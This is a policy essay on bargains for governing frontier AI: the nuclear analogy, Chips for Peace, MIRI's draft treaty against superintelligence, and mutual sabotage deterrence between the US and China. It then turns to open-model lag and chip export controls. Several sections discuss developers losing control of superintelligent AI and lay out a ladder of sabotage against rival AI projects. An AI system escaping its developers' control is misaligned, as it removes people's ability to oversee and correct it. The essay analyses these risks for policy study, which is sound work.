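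The bargain is attractive because neither side would give up any strength or have to admit the other's inspectors to its laboratories. Both would notice at once if a company published a forbidden model, but it would be much harder to spot one secretly given to an ally.

The United States has considered narrower versions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" that would deny cutting-edge AI to everyone outside a small club of American allies. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed something similar. The Decoder read the essay as a plan for democracies to separate themselves from autocracies through supply chains and export controls. Both versions treat China as a target rather than a partner, which leaves it free to supply the countries the club excludes. Competing exporters weakened nuclear controls in the same way before 1975. Amodei later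 suggested a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, which is closer to collusion because China would be party to it.

A pact against third parties would not have prevented the July attack, since the agents belonged to a leading American developer. Two leaders racing each other may cut corners on safety even if they guard their models well from terrorists. Defenders of such a pact can reply that the nuclear powers also dealt with other countries' weapons first, signing the NPT four years before SALT I, and that cooperation on the easier problem may make the harder one more manageable. That is a reasonable argument for starting with third parties, but if Amodei is right about the next six to twelve months, governments may not have four years to reach the second agreement.

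### Chips in return for safety rules

Cullen O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, proposed in July 2024 that the leading states should reward other states for restraint. His proposal, "Chips for Peace", is named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme and would bind its members to three commitments.

An international organisation would write standards for frontier AI, members would put them into their own laws, and inspectors and other members would review the results. The rules would cover only models that tests had shown to be dangerous, and governments would find developers by monitoring the biggest users of cloud computing.

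The countries that gain most from AI would also share the benefits with other states. Those states could choose among cheaper access to models, help adapting the models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, help building their own expertise, and cash.

Members would jointly keep chips, large amounts of cloud computing and dangerous model weights from countries outside the agreement. O'Keefe compares this to COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. Members could expel a country that broke the rules, and it would then lose its supply of chips and models. The export controls would also stop outsiders from using laxer rules to attract developers.

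A later proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), makes the exchange stricter. Under its "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could not import advanced chips until an international agency had certified that country's regulation of frontier AI. The proposal also suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint public–private project.

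The United States nearly tried conditional access on its own. An American rule due to take effect on 15 May 2025 would have divided countries into three groups: close allies, which could buy chips almost freely; countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia; and a large group in between. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration had signalled it would repeal the rule. No other government had agreed to the rule, so it was not a bargain, and a change of president was enough to undo it. Other governments would want something more durable before they rewrote their own laws in exchange for chips.

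China's own chips are the biggest threat to the design. If Chinese companies can make enough good chips, a country that dislikes the coalition's terms can buy from them instead. The Toda Peace Institute objects more broadly that a coalition of democracies cannot govern a risk of this size. It wants a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition to have the power to certify and restrict dangerous systems.

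O'Keefe left open whether only democracies could join the AI cartel, and noted that China had shown some willingness to prevent a catastrophe. The nuclear record supports admitting non-democracies, since the Soviet Union belonged to the suppliers' cartel from the start. An AI cartel without China might work while China has few chips to sell, but it would be more likely to last if China joined before it had many. O'Keefe also conceded that governments may go easy on their own leading companies, especially if their armed forces come to depend on them.

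### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his colleagues work, wants to stop the race altogether. Its draft agreement would ban every country from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and his colleagues believe that nobody knows how to control such a system and that it would probably cause human extinction.

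The draft has two versions, which differ on who would be in charge. Scher and colleagues begin with an executive council of the United States and China, which could later add other powers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the other parties would elect ten more. Most decisions would need only a majority, so no great power could veto them. Baruch demanded an end to the veto in 1946, particularly for punishments, and Moscow refused. The two-country version looks easier to negotiate, but it offers other states less.

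Both versions limit training by the number of calculations a run uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The annotated draft has these rules:

| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, and the treaty's agency may monitor, refuse or pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless two-thirds of the council approves an exception, for example for medical technology |
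| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

The upper limit is lower than the training compute of some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using models like these, but developers could not train new ones at that scale.

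To enforce the limits, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into sites open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster of 16 would need two years at full speed, or four at a more realistic half speed, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and break the ban.

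Better algorithms would speed this up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, and the same 16 chips could train it in under three weeks at half speed. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, which is probably the provision scientists would resist most. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers.

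Countries that refused to join would be barred from having advanced AI chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The proposal cites past interventions against weapons programmes as precedents. The recent one in Iran is not encouraging, since inspectors lost their access as a result.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would require the United States to give up its lead, might expose secrets and could last for decades. They also concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign it. President Trump has since said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should persuade leaders who understood it, and that governments could start with small confidence-building measures and add to them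 as concern grew. This is a good reason to have a draft ready before a crisis. It is less convincing as a forecast that leaders will sign, because a leader might accept the 10 per cent figure and still think that a rival's victory would be worse.

Amodei's main argument against a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz reads this as an objection to an American pause without China, and wishes Amodei would say whether he would want a pause that bound everyone. The MIRI draft would bind China too, so the objection applies only if China cheats or refuses to join.

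Others may fear that governments would use the monitoring of chips and researchers to control their own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that some of this monitoring could be misused, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They may be right, but their comparison depends on superintelligence being close and on someone being able to control it.

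### What other states would get

A pact against third parties would give other states some protection from terrorists but little else. Chips for Peace would offer them money and technology. The MIRI draft would give them access to AI for permitted uses, and the annotated version would also give every party a vote in an annual conference.

Most governments have no prospect of training a frontier model, so they would lose little by promising not to. They would lose much more by giving up open-weight models. Verdier's model of the NPT implies that the cheaper a weapon is to obtain, the more the leading states must offer or threaten. Downloading an open-weight model costs almost nothing, so the leading states would have to offset nearly the whole advantage of having it.

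Other states would also have to believe the leading states' promises. The nuclear powers did not keep several of their NPT promises, and nuclear exporters later relaxed their rules for India, which had never joined the treaty. O'Keefe notes that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's benefit-sharing programmes have fallen short. China may also offer AI with fewer conditions.

Most states accepted the NPT despite its broken promises, because they were safer if their neighbours also gave up the bomb. The same reason would apply to AI models that mainly help people make weapons. It is weaker for general-purpose models, since a country that uses one in its hospitals benefits whether or not its neighbours use one too.

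Access to a model in someone else's data centre is also easy to withdraw. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models entirely for several weeks to comply with American export controls, Fortune reported. A government whose tax office or hospitals relied on one of them would have had to manage without it. It would be safer with its own chips and a copy of the weights. But O'Keefe warns against sharing benefits that a state could keep after breaking the agreement, and he gives chips and weights as examples.

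## The case that no such bargain will hold for AI

People doubt that an AI bargain would hold for different reasons. Some think governments cannot control AI as they control fissile material, because software copies freely and almost everyone has a use for it. Some American strategists think Washington can control a good deal of it and should use that power to stay ahead of China. Others expect the two countries to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, with or without a treaty. Any one of these views can be right while the others are wrong. Even if chips were as easy to guard as plutonium, a government that valued its lead above any agreement could keep them from its rival instead of bargaining.

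### AI as the wrong kind of object

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American scholars of military technology, argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that the nuclear comparison misleads governments about what they can control. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the nuclear technology that matters most between states is weapons. AI has uses in every sector, and Horowitz and Kahn expect the most common to be commercial uses or military uses other than weapons, such as software that helps officers make decisions. They accept that AI might help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction, though in mid-2025 they were unsure whether the danger was real. They also point out that having more people with physics doctorates makes such weapons easier to build, yet nobody regulates those degrees as weapons.

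They also think AI is less excludable, meaning those who have it are less able to keep others from getting it. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. Chips are the closest thing AI has to that. But smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Export controls also give buyers a reason to look for substitutes, so Horowitz and Kahn think the controls only buy time. If open models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armed forces, there is no small group of companies left to control.

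A bomb's strategic value is also close to all-or-nothing, since even an old and crude one changes a state's position in the world. AI is more like the combustion engine, whose value depends on how well it performs. That makes it hard to say which states "have" AI, whereas the NPT could define nuclear-weapon states as those that had tested a bomb before a set date.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather model AI governance on institutions that manage widely used technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Existing regulators would write AI standards for their own fields, from bank loans to weapons testing. This approach suits harms that everyone wants to avoid, such as faulty medical software, but it would do much less to restrain a government that wanted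 a dangerous model and did not care about the standard.

Supporters of nuclear-style controls can reply that nuclear technology was also dual-use. Power and bomb programmes share most of their steps, yet the NPT spread nuclear power while restricting weapons. Natural scarcity also did less to limit nuclear weapons than Horowitz and Kahn suggest when they contrast software with finite, concentrated raw materials. Uranium is common, so fissile material stayed scarce mainly because enrichment was difficult and suppliers withheld enrichment plants. Advanced chips are scarce for similar reasons.

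In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue for treating chips like enriched uranium. They cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. They add that chips, unlike uranium, could carry built-in software that reports their location and disables them if someone smuggles them abroad. The correlation is good evidence that compute has mattered, but it doesn't show how well a determined state could manage with less. Controls on chips also don't stop anyone from copying the weights of a finished model.

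Even if Horowitz and Kahn are right, most of their objections apply to distribution controls. A cartel needs an input that outsiders lack, but the United States and China could accept limits on themselves without one, although each would need some way to check on the other. Countries can also limit weapons whose value comes in degrees, as the naval treaties did with battleships and SALT I did with missile launchers. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI's value all-or-nothing, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Much of their disagreement with MIRI is therefore about what AI will become.

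The comparison has other weak points. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, notes that governments kept the first bomb designers in isolation, while private companies lead AI and some publish their models. It adds that nuclear security depends on controlling people, but AI developers must also control a system that might outwit them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear case and found that much of what they take from it does not require the two technologies to be closely alike. Discovering that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful too. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but no reason to think a copy of the NPT would work.

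### Leading as worth more than agreeing

Some American strategists oppose a bargain because they distrust China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants AI agreements for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat, knowing that American law would make American companies comply while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. Second, it is behind in leading models and the hardware to run them, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down. They want the United States to deny China and its partners chips, chip-making tools, software and expertise, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible. According to a note at the end of the paper, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that sets out this policy of denial.

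Their argument draws on an older one about arms control in general. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, the former Pentagon official Trachtenberg (2025) repeats the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when countries need it least. The United States could easily reach agreements with Britain or France but doesn't need them, while China and Russia want to overturn the world order that Washington wants to keep. Trachtenberg cites the ABM Treaty of 1972, which American officials hoped would discourage Moscow from building more missiles by leaving both sides open to attack. Moscow's largest build-up of weapons able to strike American forces came afterwards.

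The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in The Glittering Eye's *Is Artificial Intelligence Like Nuclear Weapons?*, has put forward a milder version. He would let the United States get ahead and then hope it could enforce "OK enough" norms on everyone else. The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s is a poor precedent, because it gave Washington no such power over Moscow.

The corresponding view from Beijing is that limits would lock in American superiority. China already objects to nuclear limits on similar grounds. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They draw the lesson for AI that no rival will find a proposal fair if it preserves another country's technological lead. A Chinese official could raise the same objection to Amodei's plan.

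The United States and China each fear that limits would help the other, and either could be right, depending on the treaty. Under a shared ceiling, China could catch up while American companies waited at the limit, whereas a freeze at each country's current level would preserve the gap between them. Anyone drafting an agreement would have to find terms between these two, and might have to pay the side that did worse.

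The best reply to the argument from distrust is that the superpowers did not trust each other either. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, serious talks on the NPT began in Geneva in 1965, the year American troops went into combat in Vietnam against forces that Moscow was arming. Trachtenberg's example is also weaker than he suggests. SALT I, signed the same day as the ABM Treaty, did not limit warhead numbers, so much of the Soviet build-up was legal. Gray's remark fits the INF Treaty better, since that agreement came only once Gorbachev was in power and relations had warmed.

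Another reply is that leading in AI may be worth less than these strategists assume. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes work by Katzke, Futerman and Young that treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too. The table gives invented values for the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
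| **The United States races** | 3 | 1 |

Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint here because the winner might lose control of its own AI. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 5, the United States would do better to race whatever China did, which is the prisoner's dilemma. If the United States feared losing more, so that holding back while China raced was worth −6 instead of 0, it would need to be at least 87.5 per cent sure of Chinese restraint.

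Dodge and Hochberg would put that chance close to zero, so on their view the United States should race even in a trust dilemma. To answer them, supporters of a bargain have to show both that the two sides fear catastrophe and that Washington would discover cheating in time to respond. But Dodge and Hochberg also face a difficulty, because denying China the technology relies on the same chip bottleneck that Horowitz and Kahn think is temporary.

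### Threats in place of treaties

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that a voluntary halt would fail. Armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and the three expect states to break any treaty that is not backed by a threat of force. But they also reject an American dash for dominance, because they think China would act to stop it. They say the great powers are already in a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each state has reason not to seek dominance through superintelligence, because it must expect the others to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

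The argument starts with how much the winner of an AI race could gain. If an AI system could do research at 100 times human speed, its owner could run 10,000 copies day and night. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion". Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and the winner might invent weapons that nobody else could counter.

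Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), questioned whether any state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), reply that recursive self-improvement could make a lead of months decisive. The Modern War Institute's essay gives a reason to doubt this, citing Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread, and that absorbing them often mattered more than inventing them. If AI follows that pattern, a state has less reason to attack a rival that is ahead.

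The next premise is that rivals would see the danger and act on it. A state would want to stop the project if it feared domination or expected the project's owner to lose control of it. Critics answered that governments may lack the foresight. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks as part of their daily work. They are probably right about the spying, but ordering an attack is a bigger step, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that most past sabotage took place in wartime.

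MAIM also works differently from nuclear deterrence, despite its name. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large a prize would have to be before a nuclear first strike paid off:

*V*\* = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

Suppose a first strike costs the attacker 1 unit and retaliation would do 100 units of damage. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, a prize of about 12 units would justify it. If the chance is 10 per cent, the prize would have to be 910 units. Missiles that can survive an attack lower the chance of success, which makes it safe for both sides to wait. The paper argues that a race for human-level AI has no equivalent to this ability to retaliate, since a winner that controlled its AI would dominate everyone, and one that lost control would ruin its rivals as well as itself.

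Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. They write that it relies on stopping a project beforehand, so it needs neither retaliation nor certainty about who carried out the sabotage. This answers some objections from Wildeford and Delaney, who had faulted MAIM for lacking both. But it also means that MAIM gives states a reason to act early, unlike nuclear deterrence, which rewards patience.

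### Whether a rival could see the line

Sabotage can deter only if governments can tell when a rival is getting close. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that they can. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress may come from a new algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it surprised them. Progress may also be sudden or spread over many laboratories. A government might miss a breakthrough, or misread a national cloud-computing project and attack for no reason. By contrast, the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test from radioactive samples collected by its weather aircraft, as the Modern War Institute's essay recalls, though even then some officials would not believe it.

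Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their plan would help by encouraging inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI finds this circular, because states are supposed to win inspection access by threatening sabotage, but without that access they cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks proposes an intelligence recursion as the red line. Abecassis objects that this is the last possible moment to react, and that a recursion might be over before a rival noticed it. Developers could also approach it in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Amodei says they have already taken some of these steps.

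Defenders of deterrence reply that in most projections, automated AI research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. Hendrycks and Khoja write that American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and that nobody has tested the limit by taking down the American power grid. But an attack on a power grid is obvious to everyone, while the two governments might disagree about whether automated AI research had even started.

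### What sabotage could achieve

*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out a ladder of escalation:

1. Spies steal details of the rival's AI projects.
2. Hackers or insiders quietly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or power plants.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

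A state could try to protect its data centres by burying them, but construction would take three to five times as long, and an enemy could sabotage the site before it was finished. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that nobody could reliably protect a bid for dominance from sabotage.

Abecassis thinks sabotage would only delay an AI project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if someone corrupts it. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going at a slower pace, though he admits the sample is small.

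Threatening to delay a state's AI project may not deter it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something else it values, which would take them to the top of the escalation ladder. Abecassis adds that threats to punish are usually less stable than threats to block.

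Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and it would reveal its intentions by continuing after repeated warnings. This is a reasonable case for making states worse off if they ignore sabotage. But Hendrycks and Khoja are also retreating from the claim that each side will hold back, because they describe rivals who attack each other's projects for years.

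### Escalation, and the way back to an agreement

Arnold worries that each government might strike first because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja say that racing carries the same risk, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that the danger of escalation rises whether or not governments race. The paper predicts that a system of mutual threats would be temporary, since better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what each side has to stop, but argues that such a system could still provide time to make AI safer.

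Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme as an example of pre-emption. But the strikes left inspectors unable to monitor Iran's uranium. A country that had lost data centres to an attack would likewise have reason to hide the next ones, and model weights are far easier to hide than uranium.

Several researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, want to rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that countries show mutual restraint, reassure each other and make themselves harder to harm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to build defences against AI-enabled attacks so that it could survive a rival's breakthrough, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This strategy needs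 nobody else's consent, but it assumes that a country that came second would have time to adapt, which Hendrycks and his co-authors deny.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument is that threats could lead to an agreement. They write that a government won't accept a halt unless it can detect and stop violations, and that the ability to sabotage a violator would give it some assurance. *Superintelligence Strategy* already asks rivals for considerable cooperation. They would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the ABM Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable, and they would discuss which projects are acceptable and let inspectors verify compliance. Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, at things outsiders can see, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of compute. But the earlier the line, the more useful AI each country would have to give up, and the harder it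 would be to enforce the line by threats alone.

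## How long an AI lead lasts and whether its spread can be controlled

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. The best closed AI models, whose developers keep the weights private, are only months ahead of the best open-weight ones. That leaves governments little time to bargain from a lead unless they can slow the spread of the most advanced capabilities.

### A lead measured in months

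The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyberattacks, and estimated in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as a closed model from February on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model from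 the previous November.

The table adds other figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and one from Lyptus Research reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
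| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 cyber tasks | About 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |

It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing. AISI found that it had narrowed from six to ten months in 2025, but Epoch AI's October figure, for the newer GLM-5.3, is at the top of AISI's range. The two organisations used different tests, so comparing their figures doesn't show whether the gap has changed. The leading models also improved abruptly in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* places Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match that jump. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, a later open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2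 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The real gap may be larger than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch AI's figure from four months to nearly eight. But the people who run private tests often access open models through other companies' servers, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

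The best open models are Chinese, so these figures are a fair, though indirect, guide to how far China trails the United States. But companies in both countries also have models they have not released.

Even eight months is shorter than the negotiations behind most nuclear agreements. Serious talks on the NPT took about three years. To keep a particular dangerous ability from spreading, governments will probably have to agree on the rule before any model has it. An AI lead also ends more abruptly than a nuclear one. In 1949 one more government got the bomb, while the release of an open-weight model gives everyone with enough chips the same ability on the same day.

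### How capability spreads

Publishing a model's weights is the fastest way for it to spread, and nobody can reverse it. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards and share copies the developer cannot monitor. Running the model can also be cheap. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. A model some months behind the frontier can still do harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

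Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, but for fewer people. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is hard to prevent. A company can close suspicious accounts, but if it sells answers to the public, some buyers may still train models on them. Distillation seems to copy some abilities better than others, and The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at writing exploits. One plausible reason is that American companies' models refuse many requests for exploits, which leaves little to copy. If so, refusing dangerous requests makes dangerous abilities harder to copy, in addition to protecting against misuse.

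Published methods spread capability even when developers don't share their models. DeepSeek described how it trained R1, which Epoch AI found could rival OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Other developers could use the same techniques.

A company that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent time on them in another country. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign computing could make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. China can also make its own chips.

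Export controls on chips and chip-making tools can affect the renting of computing power and domestic chip production. They are much less effective against published model weights, theft, distillation and published methods, because each of these reduces the computing a latecomer has to do itself.

### A threshold that falls every year

Better methods also reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. If the amount falls by a factor of *r* each year, then a run that needs *C* today will need

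*C* / *r*ᵗ

after *t* years. At a threefold annual fall, the requirement after three years is 1/27 of the original. At sixfold it is 1/216. The table applies these rates to an invented training run that needs 10,000 chips today and always takes the same number of days.

| Years from now | Chips needed at threefold | Chips needed at sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,333 | 1,667 |
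| 2 | 1,111 | 278 |
| 3 | 370 | 46 |

The threefold rate is the estimate behind MIRI's draft treaty. Researchers can't observe the rate directly, so they infer it from models of different ages that score about the same. The result depends on which tests and models they choose, and the rate may not continue. This uncertainty affects how long a rule would work, as the sixfold column shows. A rule for clusters of more than 750 chips would stop covering the hypothetical training run after about 28 months at the threefold rate, but after only 17 months at the sixfold rate. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year or less. This also suggests a fast decline, although it concerns running models rather than training them.

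The amount of fissile material needed for a weapon has not fallen comparably. Centrifuges made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, but the IAEA still uses its 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. If that threshold had fallen threefold a year, it would have been about 300 grams after three years, and inspectors would have had to account for quantities that laboratories routinely handle.

How much the falling threshold matters depends on what governments are worried about. Some dangers need only a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help an amateur make a pathogen. Chip controls can delay access to that ability but will eventually fail to prevent it. Other dangers come from being ahead of a rival, for example in finding flaws in its military software. A country with more chips can use better methods too, so it may keep its lead even as older abilities take fewer chips to reach. Chip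 controls are therefore better suited to preserving a lead over China than to keeping dangerous models from terrorists, though Beijing would find the second goal easier to share.

### The makers of chips and the first American controls

Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply of advanced AI chips depends on Nvidia, the American company that designs the most widely used ones, and on SK Hynix and Samsung, two South Korean companies that make most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. American software and components are so common in this supply chain that the US government can claim authority over chips and tools made in other countries.

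The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it required licences for shipments to more than 40 countries to prevent resale, as Nikkei Asia's *Nvidia and other chip stocks sink after new U.S. export curbs* reported. It also restricted more kinds of chip-making equipment and extended those restrictions to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added high-bandwidth memory to the controls (BIS 2024).

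In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a three-tier rule that would have capped how much computing power most countries could buy (Carvajal and Liu, *Biden unveils last round of AI chip curbs aimed at China, Russia*, 2025). It also put a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the framework and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The withdrawal removed the control on model weights as well (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Washington can still restrict foreign access to models in other ways, as Anthropic's suspension of two of its models showed.

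### Chips that Beijing turned away

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200 chip, which is two generations behind its best. The next month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for such sales with case-by-case decisions. Sales to China could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to American customers, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen anyone who used them remotely.

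One argument for the sales was that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Beijing seems to have agreed. Although Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips. In July an American official told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August China let some in under its own import licences. ByteDance and Tencent each had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

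By November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China but did not explain why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that the company had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products there in the previous quarter.

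Proposals to reward China with chips in return for restraint can work only if China is willing to depend on the supplier, but Beijing was willing to leave several hundred thousand chips in storage to avoid depending on an American company.

### The rule of November 2026

Washington moved to restrict rented computing at the same time. In May BIS had confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries also need a licence to obtain advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But those subsidiaries could still rent time on chips owned by others.

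On 16 November BIS filed a rule that restricts such rentals, and it took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American government's measure of computing power. The same applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count together, so a customer cannot escape the limit by splitting its work among them. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for such customers.

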